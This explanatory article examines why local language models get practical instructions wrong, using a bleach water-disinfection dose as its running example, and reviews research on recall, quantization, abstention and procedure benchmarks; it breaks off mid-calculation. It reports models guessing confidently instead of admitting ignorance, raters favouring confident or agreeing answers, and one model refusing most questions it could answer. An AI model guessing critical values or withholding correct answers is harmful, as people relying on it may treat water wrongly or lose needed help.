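# Errors in practical instructions from local language models, and how to check them offline

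## Local models, practical instructions and what checking means

A local language model is a program that runs on a person's own computer or phone and answers written questions without an internet connection. People ask local models the same practical questions they ask online chatbots, such as how to mix a cleaning solution, how to stop a tap dripping or when to plant beans. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, and someone without a connection has fewer ways to tell them apart.

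Consider a person in a power cut after a flood. The tap water may be contaminated and there is no gas left for the camping stove, so the person asks the model on their phone how to make the water safe. The reply is to add two drops of household bleach per litre, stir, and wait 30 minutes. For most bleach in American shops that is correct. CDC's *How to Make Water Safe in an Emergency*, the guide of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has the same dose and the same wait for bleach with 5% to 9% sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient. For 1% bleach, though, the dose is 10 drops. A person with a bottle of the weak kind would put in a fifth of what the water needs, on the strength of an answer that is fine for most other households. (Cloudy or very cold water needs double the dose in either case.)

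### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of writing, adjusting a long list of numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model then answers a question by generating one token after another. The phone in the power cut has no copy of the CDC table. If the model answers "two drops", it does so because its parameters make that continuation likely.

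The same process produces false statements. LocalChat's *Safety*, the warning page of an app for running models on one's own computer, gives the example of a model that is asked how many kilograms there are in a pound. It may answer 2.7 if those are the most likely characters, though the correct figure is about 0.45. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. LocalChat's developer adds that a model tends to be right more often about facts that appear often in its training text than about niche ones. If so, a model should do better on ordinary bleach than on the 1% kind, though this is a guess.

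A model answers closed-book when it uses only its parameters, as in the power cut. In retrieval, other software first finds passages in a document collection and gives them to the model with the question. This works offline if the documents are on the device. Abstention means replying "I don't know" or declining to answer instead of guessing.

### What fits on which device

People describe a model's size by its number of parameters, in billions, so an 8B model has eight billion. "Weights" is another word for parameters, and a model has open weights if its developer publishes them for anyone to download and run. Epoch AI, an AI research group, uses the term this way on its tracking page *Open-weight models*. A model with open weights may still be too large to run locally. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is free to download but has 2.8 trillion parameters.

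At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes of memory, so a billion parameters take 2 GB. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a billion parameters take 0.5 GB, plus some overhead. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still need about 1,400 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for any computer a person is likely to own.

A model can use only part of a phone's memory. An iPhone with 12 GB leaves about 6 GB for a model and its working data, according to *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, a launch post from PrismML, a company that compresses models. Google's memory estimates for its open-weight Gemma 4 family give a fair picture of the range of memory that local models need in late 2026.

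| Device | Example | Memory for the model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Gemma 4 E2B, mobile version | 1.1 GB | Google |
| Phone | Gemma 4 E4B, mobile version | 2.5 GB | Google |
| High-end phone | Bonsai 27B, about 1 bit per parameter | 3.9 GB | PrismML |
| Laptop | Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit | 6.7 GB | Google |
| Workstation | Gemma 4 31B, 4-bit | 17.5 GB | Google |
| Workstation with a lot of memory | Gemma 4 31B, 16-bit | 69.9 GB | Google |

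The "E" in the two smallest names stands for "effective". E2B has more than two billion parameters, but Google leaves some large lookup tables out of the count. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle at this size. In Google's tests, E2B generated 56 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and 8 a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Even the slower rate is around reading speed. For workstations, The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer and presses Washington on open-weight AI* describes a current 30B model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

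PrismML compressed Qwen3.6 27B from about 54 GB at 16 bits to 3.9 GB, and the model's average score on the company's own set of 15 benchmarks fell from 85.0 to 76.1. Scores fell by less than 4 points in mathematics, nearly 10 in the knowledge category and more than 12 in following instructions. PrismML emphasizes the mathematics and coding results, but the knowledge score is probably more relevant to someone asking about bleach. None of the 15 benchmarks specifically tests practical instructions.

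In the autumn, Edge0 (2026), a developer of on-device models, reported running a 35B model on a phone in about 2.5 GB and a 145B model on a laptop with peak memory of 29 GB. The laptop model needs more than that 29 GB, because by the company's own description it also keeps a library of about 40 GB in system memory and reads about another 48 GB from the disk. Edge0 also notes that most on-device models had fewer than 10B parameters before September 2026. Older tests of "local models" are therefore mostly tests of small ones, and whether their results apply to the new large ones is an open question. Size does affect the quality of instructions, as the failure rates of generated procedures show.

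### Why people run models locally, and what they ask

The most common reason given for running a model locally is privacy. The machine-learning researcher Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, values open models partly because people may not want to share personal data and intellectual property with the companies that run closed ones. Another reason is cost. In *Run Meta Llama 3.1 8B Survive V3 on iPhone, iPad & Mac*, a product page for the chat app Private LLM, the vendor promises a one-time purchase, no charge per message and conversations that never reach a server. Hardware and electricity still cost money, as Edge0 concedes. Other people have no connection, because they are far from a mast or because a storm has brought it down.

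These reasons affect how people can check a model's answers. Someone who runs a model at home for privacy can open a browser and look up the CDC table, but a person on a flooded street can't and has to use whatever is in the house.

The best figures on how many people want instructions from a model come from ChatGPT, an online service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted the service. Practical guidance was among the three most common topics, but that category includes tutoring and fitness advice. How-to advice alone made up about 8.5% of conversations. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites that share as a reason to test how well models write instructions.

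The share of conversations that involve practical guidance varies by population. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports a share of 14.7% in Australia, compared with 28.8% globally, although the two figures come from different datasets, which may explain some of the gap.

None of this measures local use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's running update of its usage statistics, covers only messages in individual ChatGPT accounts. A comparable count for local models would be hard to make because researchers can't sample conversations that stay on a phone. The share of how-to questions among local users could be higher or lower than 8.5%, though people who install a survival model presumably use it for survival questions.

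### Offline models as emergency equipment

Some people recommend local models for situations like the opening example. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* advises readers to put an open-weight model on a flash drive and pack it with the water filter and matches. Its author is a former paramedic from the Louisiana coast who teaches emergency management and whose home town Hurricane Katrina nearly destroyed. The author has a point about preparation, because most people look things up only when they need them, and after a hurricane the network is down when they do.

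The evidence for the model's usefulness is thinner. The author describes asking how to purify water with charcoal, sand and a plastic bottle, and getting a clear step-by-step plan within seconds, but the essay reports no check of whether the plan would produce safe water. The CDC warns that even manufactured portable filters do not remove viruses, and advises adding a disinfectant after filtering. A home-made filter of sand and charcoal is unlikely to do better, so a plan that ended with filtering would have left out disinfection, the most important step.

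The vendor Private LLM goes further, promoting an 8B model named SurviveV3 as a "dependable" offline advisor that runs on an iPhone 15 Pro. The model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra training on survival material. One sample question in the announcement is how to purify water with the contents of a typical backpack. The vendor suggests pairing SurviveV3 with a medical model for first aid and triage. The announcement contains no accuracy test for either model. It does claim greater accuracy for the app's quantization method, but this refers to how closely the compressed model matches the original, and a close match would also reproduce the original's errors, such as a wrong dose.

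The *Model Card* (2025) for gpt-oss-surviveV1, a 20B survival model, makes more modest claims. This fact sheet, which accompanies the download, puts medical advice and emergency response outside the intended use and asks users always to verify the information. It gives no accuracy scores either. A disclaimer says the developer assumes that a model of this size lacks the depth of knowledge to produce dangerous content. That may be reasonable for weapon recipes, but missing knowledge is itself a danger to someone treating water, because a model that knows too little about bleach is likely to get the dose wrong.

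The model card and LocalChat both advise users to verify the model's answers, and LocalChat's developer recommends double-checking every fact "with research". Neither explains how to do that in an emergency when the network is down.

### Procedures and critical values

A procedure is an ordered list of actions meant to reach a stated goal. A short example is treating water with bleach, which involves filtering the water if it is cloudy, reading the bleach's strength on the label, adding the right number of drops, stirring, and waiting.

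Chang and colleagues use the term critical failure for an error serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. It can be a missing step, an unnecessary step, a contradiction or vagueness. In one of their examples, a model wrote a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker and left out the cooking times and the heat and lid settings. Failure rates therefore count harmless errors, such as those that spoil a snack, along with dangerous ones, such as those that leave water unsafe. The valid-plan rate is the share of generated procedures in which a judge, human or automatic, finds no critical failure.

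Many of the errors that matter are a single wrong number. A critical value is a dose, temperature, time, part or setting that ruins the result or causes harm if it is wrong. In the water example, the drops per litre and the 30 minutes are critical values, and so is the strength of the bleach, which was missing from the model's reply. The choice between a jug and a saucepan for mixing is not critical, as long as the container is clean. A procedure can have every step in the right order and still fail because one critical value is wrong, so these are the values to check first when time is short.

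A statement is verifiable if the user can test it against something other than the model. Asking the same model again doesn't count, because the second answer comes from the same parameters as the first. Verifiability also depends on what the user has at hand. A user can easily check the strength of bleach on a labelled bottle, but checking is close to impossible if someone has poured the bleach into an old lemonade bottle.

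### Three ways to check an answer

One way to check an answer is to compare it with a source such as a manual, a printed table or a label. The CDC's first instruction for disinfecting water with bleach is to follow the directions for drinking water on the bottle, if it has any, and otherwise to look for the concentration there, which is possible even in a power cut.

Official sources can also disagree or contain errors. In *Emergency Disinfection of Drinking Water*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells people to boil water for three minutes instead of one at altitudes above 5,000 feet, while CDC sets the threshold at 6,500. Someone living between those altitudes can boil for three minutes, which only uses a little more fuel. EPA also converts 5,000 feet to 1,000 metres, when the correct figure is about 1,500. This error is harmless because it can only cause unnecessary boiling,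 but it is on an official page that the agency last updated in February 2026.

Another way is to ask a second person or use a tool that works independently of the model, such as a calculator. EPA lists a drinking water hotline, which needs a telephone line but no internet, and a neighbour who has treated water before may be closer. By CDC's measurements, two drops are about 0.1 mL, and that much 5% bleach contains roughly 5 mg of sodium hypochlorite. Ten drops of 1% bleach, about 0.5 mL, contain the same amount, but two drops contain only 1 mg. Anyone who knows the table for ordinary bleach and reads the label can therefore find the error in the opening example with simple arithmetic. They still need a source, or someone who knows, to confirm that 5 mg per litre is enough.

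The remaining way is to check the physical result. According to EPA, the water should smell slightly of chlorine after 30 minutes. If it doesn't, EPA advises repeating the dose and waiting another 15 minutes. This check could well catch an underdose before anyone drinks the water. But the smell is evidence only that some chlorine remains. CDC warns that disinfectants work less well than boiling against the parasites *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia*, and that neither method makes water safe if it contains fuel or toxic chemicals. Someone who suspects fuel in the floodwater should use bottled water or find another supply.

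## How wrong quantities, missing steps and wrong order get into an answer

The bleach answer in the power cut got one number wrong. The model may never have stored the dose for 1% bleach, or it may have confused it with the dose for ordinary bleach. It also had no information about which bottle was in the house. The cause matters because a larger or newer model helps with some of these problems but not others. Most of the evidence comes from closed-book tests with short factual questions, usually about people and places, and many of them used models running on a company's servers.

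### How much a model can store

A model answering without looking anything up can recall a dose only if the dose is stored in its parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on controlled sets of facts so they could calculate how much information each model had stored. They found about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Morris and colleagues later used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

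At 2 bits per parameter, a 4B model can store at most 8 billion bits, or 1 GB. At 3.6 bits, the limit is 1.8 GB. Everything the model can recall has to fit in that space, from football results to facts about bleach. These limits assume ideal training, so real models probably store less.

A whole number of drops from 1 to 16 takes only 4 bits to store, but the model also has to tie that number to one product, one strength and one volume of water, and there are a great many products. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take a model with about 1,000 billion parameters, 250 times as many as a 4B model has.

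Rare facts drop out first because of how training works. Each time a fact appears in the training text, the developer's software nudges the parameters towards predicting it. A fact in ten thousand documents gets ten thousand nudges, while a fact on one product's label may get one. A fact about a famous subject can still be rare. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them mention when it opened. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that for well-known subjects, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time.

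A brand of bleach is probably similar, in that its name appears everywhere but the dose for drinking water appears in only a handful of places. A dose is also like a year because any number of the right size looks plausible. In Li's tests, models got 37% to 47% of questions about years wrong, but fewer than 1% of questions about capital cities.

### What larger and newer models recall

Li, chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, designed the probes to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li reasoned that a fact such as a founding year can't be deduced, so a model that answers many such questions must have enough parameters to store the answers.

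The 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. Li sorted them by testing them on models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if a 32B model answers it correctly and a 7B model doesn't. None of the models correctly answered any question in the seventh tier. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal. After a check for ambiguous questions, 1,311 remained.

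Li then compared scores with sizes for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. At that rate, going from a 4B model on a phone to a 31B model on a workstation would add about 14 points but take nearly eight times the memory.

Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used per token. A fast model of this type can therefore score higher than its speed suggests, but the device still has to store all of its parameters.

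The most important finding for local models is that newer ones may score no higher than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the gain could well be zero. Even the top of that range is only about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that depend more on reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Someone who replaces an old 4B model with a new one can expect better reasoning, but probably not more rare facts.

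Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version of the study and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Their corrections cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version has new scoring and fewer questions. But the lack of progress over time held up in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, and this result doesn't depend on estimating the size of closed models.

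Li's paper contrasts factual knowledge with "procedural capability", which improves quickly in small models. The term means reasoning, parsing and following instructions, not knowing how to do a practical task such as fixing a tap. The paper's questions are about researchers, institutions, places and dates, so applying the results to doses is an inference. It seems a fair one for critical values, which a model mostly has to remember. A model can work out other parts of a procedure. For example, a model with a general grasp of chemistry could infer that dirt in cloudy water uses up chlorine, and so that filtering comes first.

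Letting a model reason before it answers improved recall only slightly. Across 30 pairs of models with and without this step, the average gain was 2.3 points, and there was no gain in the hardest tier.

### What quantization costs

Quantization could make the storage problem worse because it stores the same parameters in less memory. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They asked three models that fit on ordinary computers 9,696 factual questions each, first at full precision and again after compressing the models with common methods.

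| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0–63.2% | 60.1–60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.0–73.1% | 70.3–70.6%; one file 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 71.4–72.2% |

(The paper labels the 71.4% result as 8-bit, but the only matching file in its list of models is a 4-bit one.)

At 8 bits, scores fell by less than one point. At 4 bits, the usual choice for phones and laptops, they fell by roughly 3 to 6 points, except for one file whose score fell much further. The drop tended to be largest for facts that the models already often got wrong. One 4-bit version of the 14B model still got every capital city right, but its score on naming people's mothers fell from 59% to 49%. If doses are affected like other weakly stored facts, the average drop understates the loss of accuracy on doses.

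The collapsed file, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 14B, scored 1% on questions about people's mothers but still got 79% of capital cities right, so someone who downloaded it and tried a few easy questions might well have kept it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantization is a sound way to compress models, and the results from the other files support them. The 4-bit versions of the 14B model that did not collapse take about 7 GB and beat the 7B model at full precision, which takes about 14 GB. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits therefore looks like the better choice.

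That study didn't cover models compressed below 4 bits, so it doesn't show how much knowledge the most heavily compressed phone models lose. But file size limits how much a model can store. PrismML's Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB, or about 31 billion bits. A 27B model that had stored 2 bits of fact per parameter would hold 54 billion bits, more than would fit in that file. The original model may have stored less, but some loss of knowledge is still to be expected, and it would fit the drop in PrismML's own knowledge score.

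### Why models guess

When a dose isn't stored in a model's parameters, the useful reply is "I don't know", but models often give a number anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all in the wrong season.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the initial training on large amounts of text. A model that generates answers can also be used to judge them, by checking whether it gives an answer a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate in generating is at least about twice its error rate in judging, apart from some correction terms. So if the training text doesn't contain enough information to tell true answers from false ones, the model will judge badly and therefore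 also generate badly.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a simpler rule for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The rule doesn't carry over exactly to doses, because similar products have similar doses, but a dose that appears on one label and nowhere else is the kind of fact it describes.

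The second part explains why the guessing survives later training, when developers try to make the model helpful and truthful. Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. On most tests a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which is better than 0 however small p is. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train the model to guess every time. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit.

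They propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test would announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score from guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, and should abstain. (For a threshold of 75% the paper has a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, so that a wrong dose costs more than a wrong birthday. The authors consider that impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

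Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It is persuasive about the incentive, but a list of benchmarks can't establish how much of the guessing that incentive causes. Human preferences may be another source. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them.

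The latter paper also discusses a more pessimistic argument by Xu and colleagues, that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know". They are right, but such a program would be of little use to someone whose question wasn't on the list, such as one about an unusual bleach product. The practical question is whether developers can make a useful model say "I don't know" more often when its answer would be wrong.

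Language models can avoid many wrong answers by abstaining more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's online models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher. But if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

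The contrast between developers is just as large in Li's three hardest tiers, where models usually lack the answer. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining 89% to 97% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini did so only 3% to 4% of the time. That suggests developers can train small models to decline, though OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of nano and mini, and both run online rather than locally.

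Better evidence for local models comes from *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models, including several that fit on a laptop or workstation. Software picks a random subject from Wikidata and asks the model for a short overview with three particular facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. But Llama abstained in 31% of cases and Gemma in under 3%, so Llama described the wrong thing in 30% of its replies and Gemma in 59%. The automatic filter that classified the replies agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, but its errors would not easily explain such a wide gap.

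The survival model SurviveV3 is also based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its extra training may have made it abstain more or less often. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

Abstention also has drawbacks. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b declined to answer 56% of the KGHaluBench questions, and about half of the answers it gave were still about the wrong thing. A model may also decline when it has the answer. Li found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions in the fifth tier, whereas its predecessor refused 15% and scored much higher overall. Someone with no other source is worse off when a model withholds a correct dose, but less so than if they trusted a wrong one.

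### Similar products, units and editions

A model's guesses are rarely random, because it continues text in ways that resemble its training data. Instructions for similar products are much alike, so the model can give the instructions for the wrong one. Even when the question is about 1% bleach, most of the relevant training text is about ordinary bleach, so the model is likely to give the usual dose of "two drops". Li cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which popular facts crowded out less popular ones.

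There seem to be no direct measurements of this for household products. The closest test used software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open-weight models to use nonexistent packages and features with believable names. Models of 7B parameters or fewer made something up in 88% of cases, and those of 80B or more in 61%. Size helped far more with requests that were impossible in theory, where the rate fell from 84% to 32%. This fits Li's results, since reasoning can show a model that something is impossible in theory but not which products are on the market.

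One of the invented names was dotenv-vault-lite. The largest model in the study, with 671B parameters, replied with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. The options closely resemble those of dotenv, a real and very common package, so the model had in effect described dotenv under the invented name. In the same way, a person who asks about an obscure weedkiller could get the dose for a well-known one.

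The models caught misspelled names 86% of the time but had trouble with ordinary-looking ones. Two thirds of the made-up answers came with no caveat, and presenting a request as routine work instead of as a question raised the rate by 21 percentage points. So neither a confident tone nor a familiar-sounding product name is a reason to trust the answer.

Units can get mixed up in the same way. Two drops per litre is about eight drops per US gallon, and both versions are common in American instructions. A model that writes eight drops per litre gives four times the intended dose. A dose can also be right for the bleach sold in one country but wrong for the bleach sold in another. When a herbicide gets a new label, much of the text about it still follows the old one.

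Sometimes the model copies an error from its training data. A model trained on the EPA page, for example, could repeat that page's wrong conversion of feet to metres. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of hallucination, under the name "garbage in, garbage out".

### What the model does not ask

During the power cut, the person didn't mention the strength of the bleach, and the model's reply didn't include a question about it. More parameters or perfect recall of the CDC table wouldn't have helped.

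Kalai and colleagues leave this kind of error out of their analysis. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They don't count this as an error because nothing in the question shows which kind the user meant. Most factual benchmarks use questions specific enough to have one answer, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often a model answers the wrong version of a practical question.

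Tests that accept only a final answer also give no credit to a model that replies "What strength is your bleach?" OpenAI states in its published guidelines for model behaviour that asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. A small local model may not ask, so it is safer to include the details in the question. For treating water with bleach, these are the strength on the label, the volume of water, and whether the water is cloudy or very cold. However, people unfamiliar with the procedure often don't know which details matter.

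### Missing steps and wrong order

The tests described so far check single facts, so the causes of errors in the steps themselves are more a matter of inference. One likely cause is that people who write instructions leave out what they expect readers to know, such as turning off the water before taking a tap apart. A model trained on such text will tend to leave out the same steps, and a beginner won't notice they are missing.

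A model can also make these errors by reproducing the standard procedure when the situation calls for a different one. Dasu and colleagues included some classic programming exercises with a small change that makes the textbook solution wrong, because models are known to return the memorized solution anyway. Similarly, when a user asks for a repair without a certain tool or a recipe with a substitute ingredient, the model may give the usual procedure with one word changed, even though the substitution also requires an extra step or a longer wait.

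A model can put steps in the wrong order because it can't go back to insert one it missed. If filtering becomes a likely continuation only after the model has written "add the bleach", the filtering step comes too late. A model that first writes a draft or works through the problem has a chance to correct the order.

Some evidence suggests that working through a problem helps with errors of this general type. In ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered directly and repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The related reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. A model can also write out its working when it scales a dose from one litre to twenty, or when it checks whether each step has what it needs from the step before. Working through the problem doesn't recover a dose that the model never stored. It also takes time on a slow device. A Raspberry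 Pi generating 8 tokens a second takes about two minutes to write a draft of 1,000 tokens.

### How small errors add up

A procedure gives errors many chances to get in. Suppose that each step has the same probability p of being wrong and that errors in different steps are independent. One step is right with probability 1 − p. Two steps are both right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n steps are all right with probability

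(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a 10-step procedure will be entirely right 74% of the time and a 20-step procedure 54% of the time.

| Error rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

An error rate that seems low for a single fact is rather high for a long procedure. To get all 20 steps right nine times out of ten, a model would need an error rate of about 0.5% per step.

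Errors in an answer are only approximately independent, however. If a model confuses one product with another at the start, the dose, the waiting time and the safety advice may all be wrong. In KGHaluBench, 55% of the answers from models between 8B and 32B didn't match the subject at all, compared with 12% for the large online models. An early error can also cause later ones, because the model bases what it writes next partly on what it has already written.

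Errors cluster somewhat even when the model has the right subject. KGHaluBench checks three facts in each such answer, and the large online models got all three right in about 41% of them. If the errors were independent and equally likely, about 16% of answers would have had two or three wrong facts, but 19% did. For the smaller models, the expected share was 49% and the actual share was 53%. These differences are modest, so the formula is fairly accurate for facts about a correctly identified subject.

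When errors cluster, more procedures are flawless than the formula predicts from the average error rate. Suppose that half of all questions concern familiar tasks, with a 1% error rate per step, and half concern unfamiliar ones, with 5%. The average is 3%, for which the formula predicts that 54% of 20-step procedures will have no errors, but the actual share is 59%. For unfamiliar tasks alone, it is 36%.

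Some steps are also more error-prone than others, which pushes the result the other way. A model is much more likely to get the number of drops wrong than the instruction to stir. In an extreme case, 19 of 20 steps are certain to be right and the remaining one has a 60% chance of error. The average is again 3%, but only 40% of the procedures are right, and checking that single step would catch every error. A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the outcome, so the formula can't replace measured failure rates for whole procedures.

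## Choosing a model: how often generated procedures fail

Two large tests of generated procedures, both published in 2026, included models that fit on a laptop or workstation as well as large online ones. All the models answered without consulting any references. A model with about 8B parameters wrote a usable procedure roughly a third of the time in one test and a little over half the time in the other. The best online models did so 68% and 92% of the time.

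### How the tests work

Chang and colleagues built their test, How2Bench, starting from 980,000 tutorial web pages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extract a goal and a list of steps from each, and threw out nearly two thirds of them. How2Bench is a sample of 7,000 of the remaining procedures, 500 in each of 14 topics such as food, health, transport and electronics. A model gets the goal, a list of materials and tools, and the number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each a single short sentence.

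*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, in 81 categories ranging from Android phones to garden pests. The model gets only the title of the task, such as how to make cake flour from all-purpose flour, and can write any number of steps.

It is impractical to carry out thousands of procedures, so both benchmarks use a judge, an 8B language model that compares the generated steps with the original ones and lists any critical failures. The judge is instructed to accept a different method if it would also work. On samples of 200 procedures, How2Bench's judge agreed with the majority of three people 80.5% of the time, and StepBench's judge 82.5%. These rates are better than they seem, because people also disagree with each other. Individual annotators for How2Bench agreed with their colleagues 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

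The choice of judge is still a problem for anyone who wants to know the actual failure rate. When Chang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with its reasoning step switched on, it scored 38.5% with the standard judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 as the judge and 20.1% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking of the online models stayed the same under all four judges they tried. The scores are therefore much better for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model will fail.

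The original procedures can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 rated 96.6% of those in How2Bench as reasonable. It also edited the StepBench procedures, removing steps it labeled unnecessary and reordering others. In a sample of the edited procedures, only 81.5% were judged correct by most annotators. A judge that compares an answer with a faulty original can fail a good answer or pass a bad one.

### Scores by size

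The memory figures below are for 4-bit quantization, without overhead.

| Model | Memory | How2Bench | StepBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2 GB | 30% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 2 GB | not tested | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.5 GB | 30% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 GB | not tested | 54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 GB | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 GB | not tested | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.5 GB | not tested | 74% |
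| Qwen3 32B | 16 GB | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | online | 64% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | online | 68% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | online | not tested | 92% |

Larger models score higher. Qwen3 32B scores 11 points higher than Qwen3 8B on How2Bench and 19 points higher on StepBench, but it needs four times the memory. The 14B model gets more than half of the StepBench gain with less than twice the memory of the 8B. A 1B OLMo 2 model scored 6% on How2Bench, which is too low for practical use.

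Rahmani and colleagues list the uncompressed model files. A 4-bit copy would probably do slightly worse, as most 4-bit models did on Wang and colleagues' factual questions.

The original version of Qwen3 4B wrote a valid plan 11% of the time, while a later version with the same number of parameters did so 57% of the time, slightly better than the 8B model. The original's low score probably isn't due to a lack of knowledge, because the two versions did about equally well at putting shuffled steps in order, and on How2Bench the 4B model was only about 6 points behind the 8B. Rahmani and colleagues don't explain the difference. Formatting may be the cause, because their software counts any answer it can't read as a failure. Two downloads with the same size and nearly the same name can perform very differently, so the exact version matters when choosing a model.

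Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B both score at least 20 points higher on StepBench than on How2Bench. Procedure length probably explains much of the gap. How2Bench procedures have 5 to 15 steps, while half of those in StepBench have four or fewer. How2Bench also requires a fixed number of short sentences. If the original has eight steps and the model would have used ten, it has to merge or drop something, and the judge may count what is lost as a critical failure. The goals in How2Bench are also more specific, because Chang and colleagues had them rewritten to state the constraints and the expected outcome, and each constraint is another thing the model can get wrong.

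Real use is closer to StepBench in that people rarely tell a model how many steps to write. But many practical jobs have more than four steps.

### Longer procedures and the order of steps

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the number of steps with a regression that adjusts for topic, the number of materials and how wordy the answer is. They found that each additional step multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.74 for Qwen3 8B and 0.85 for GPT-5.

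Take a task that Qwen3 8B would get right 35% of the time. The odds are 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. For a similar task with five more steps, they are

0.54 × 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.12,

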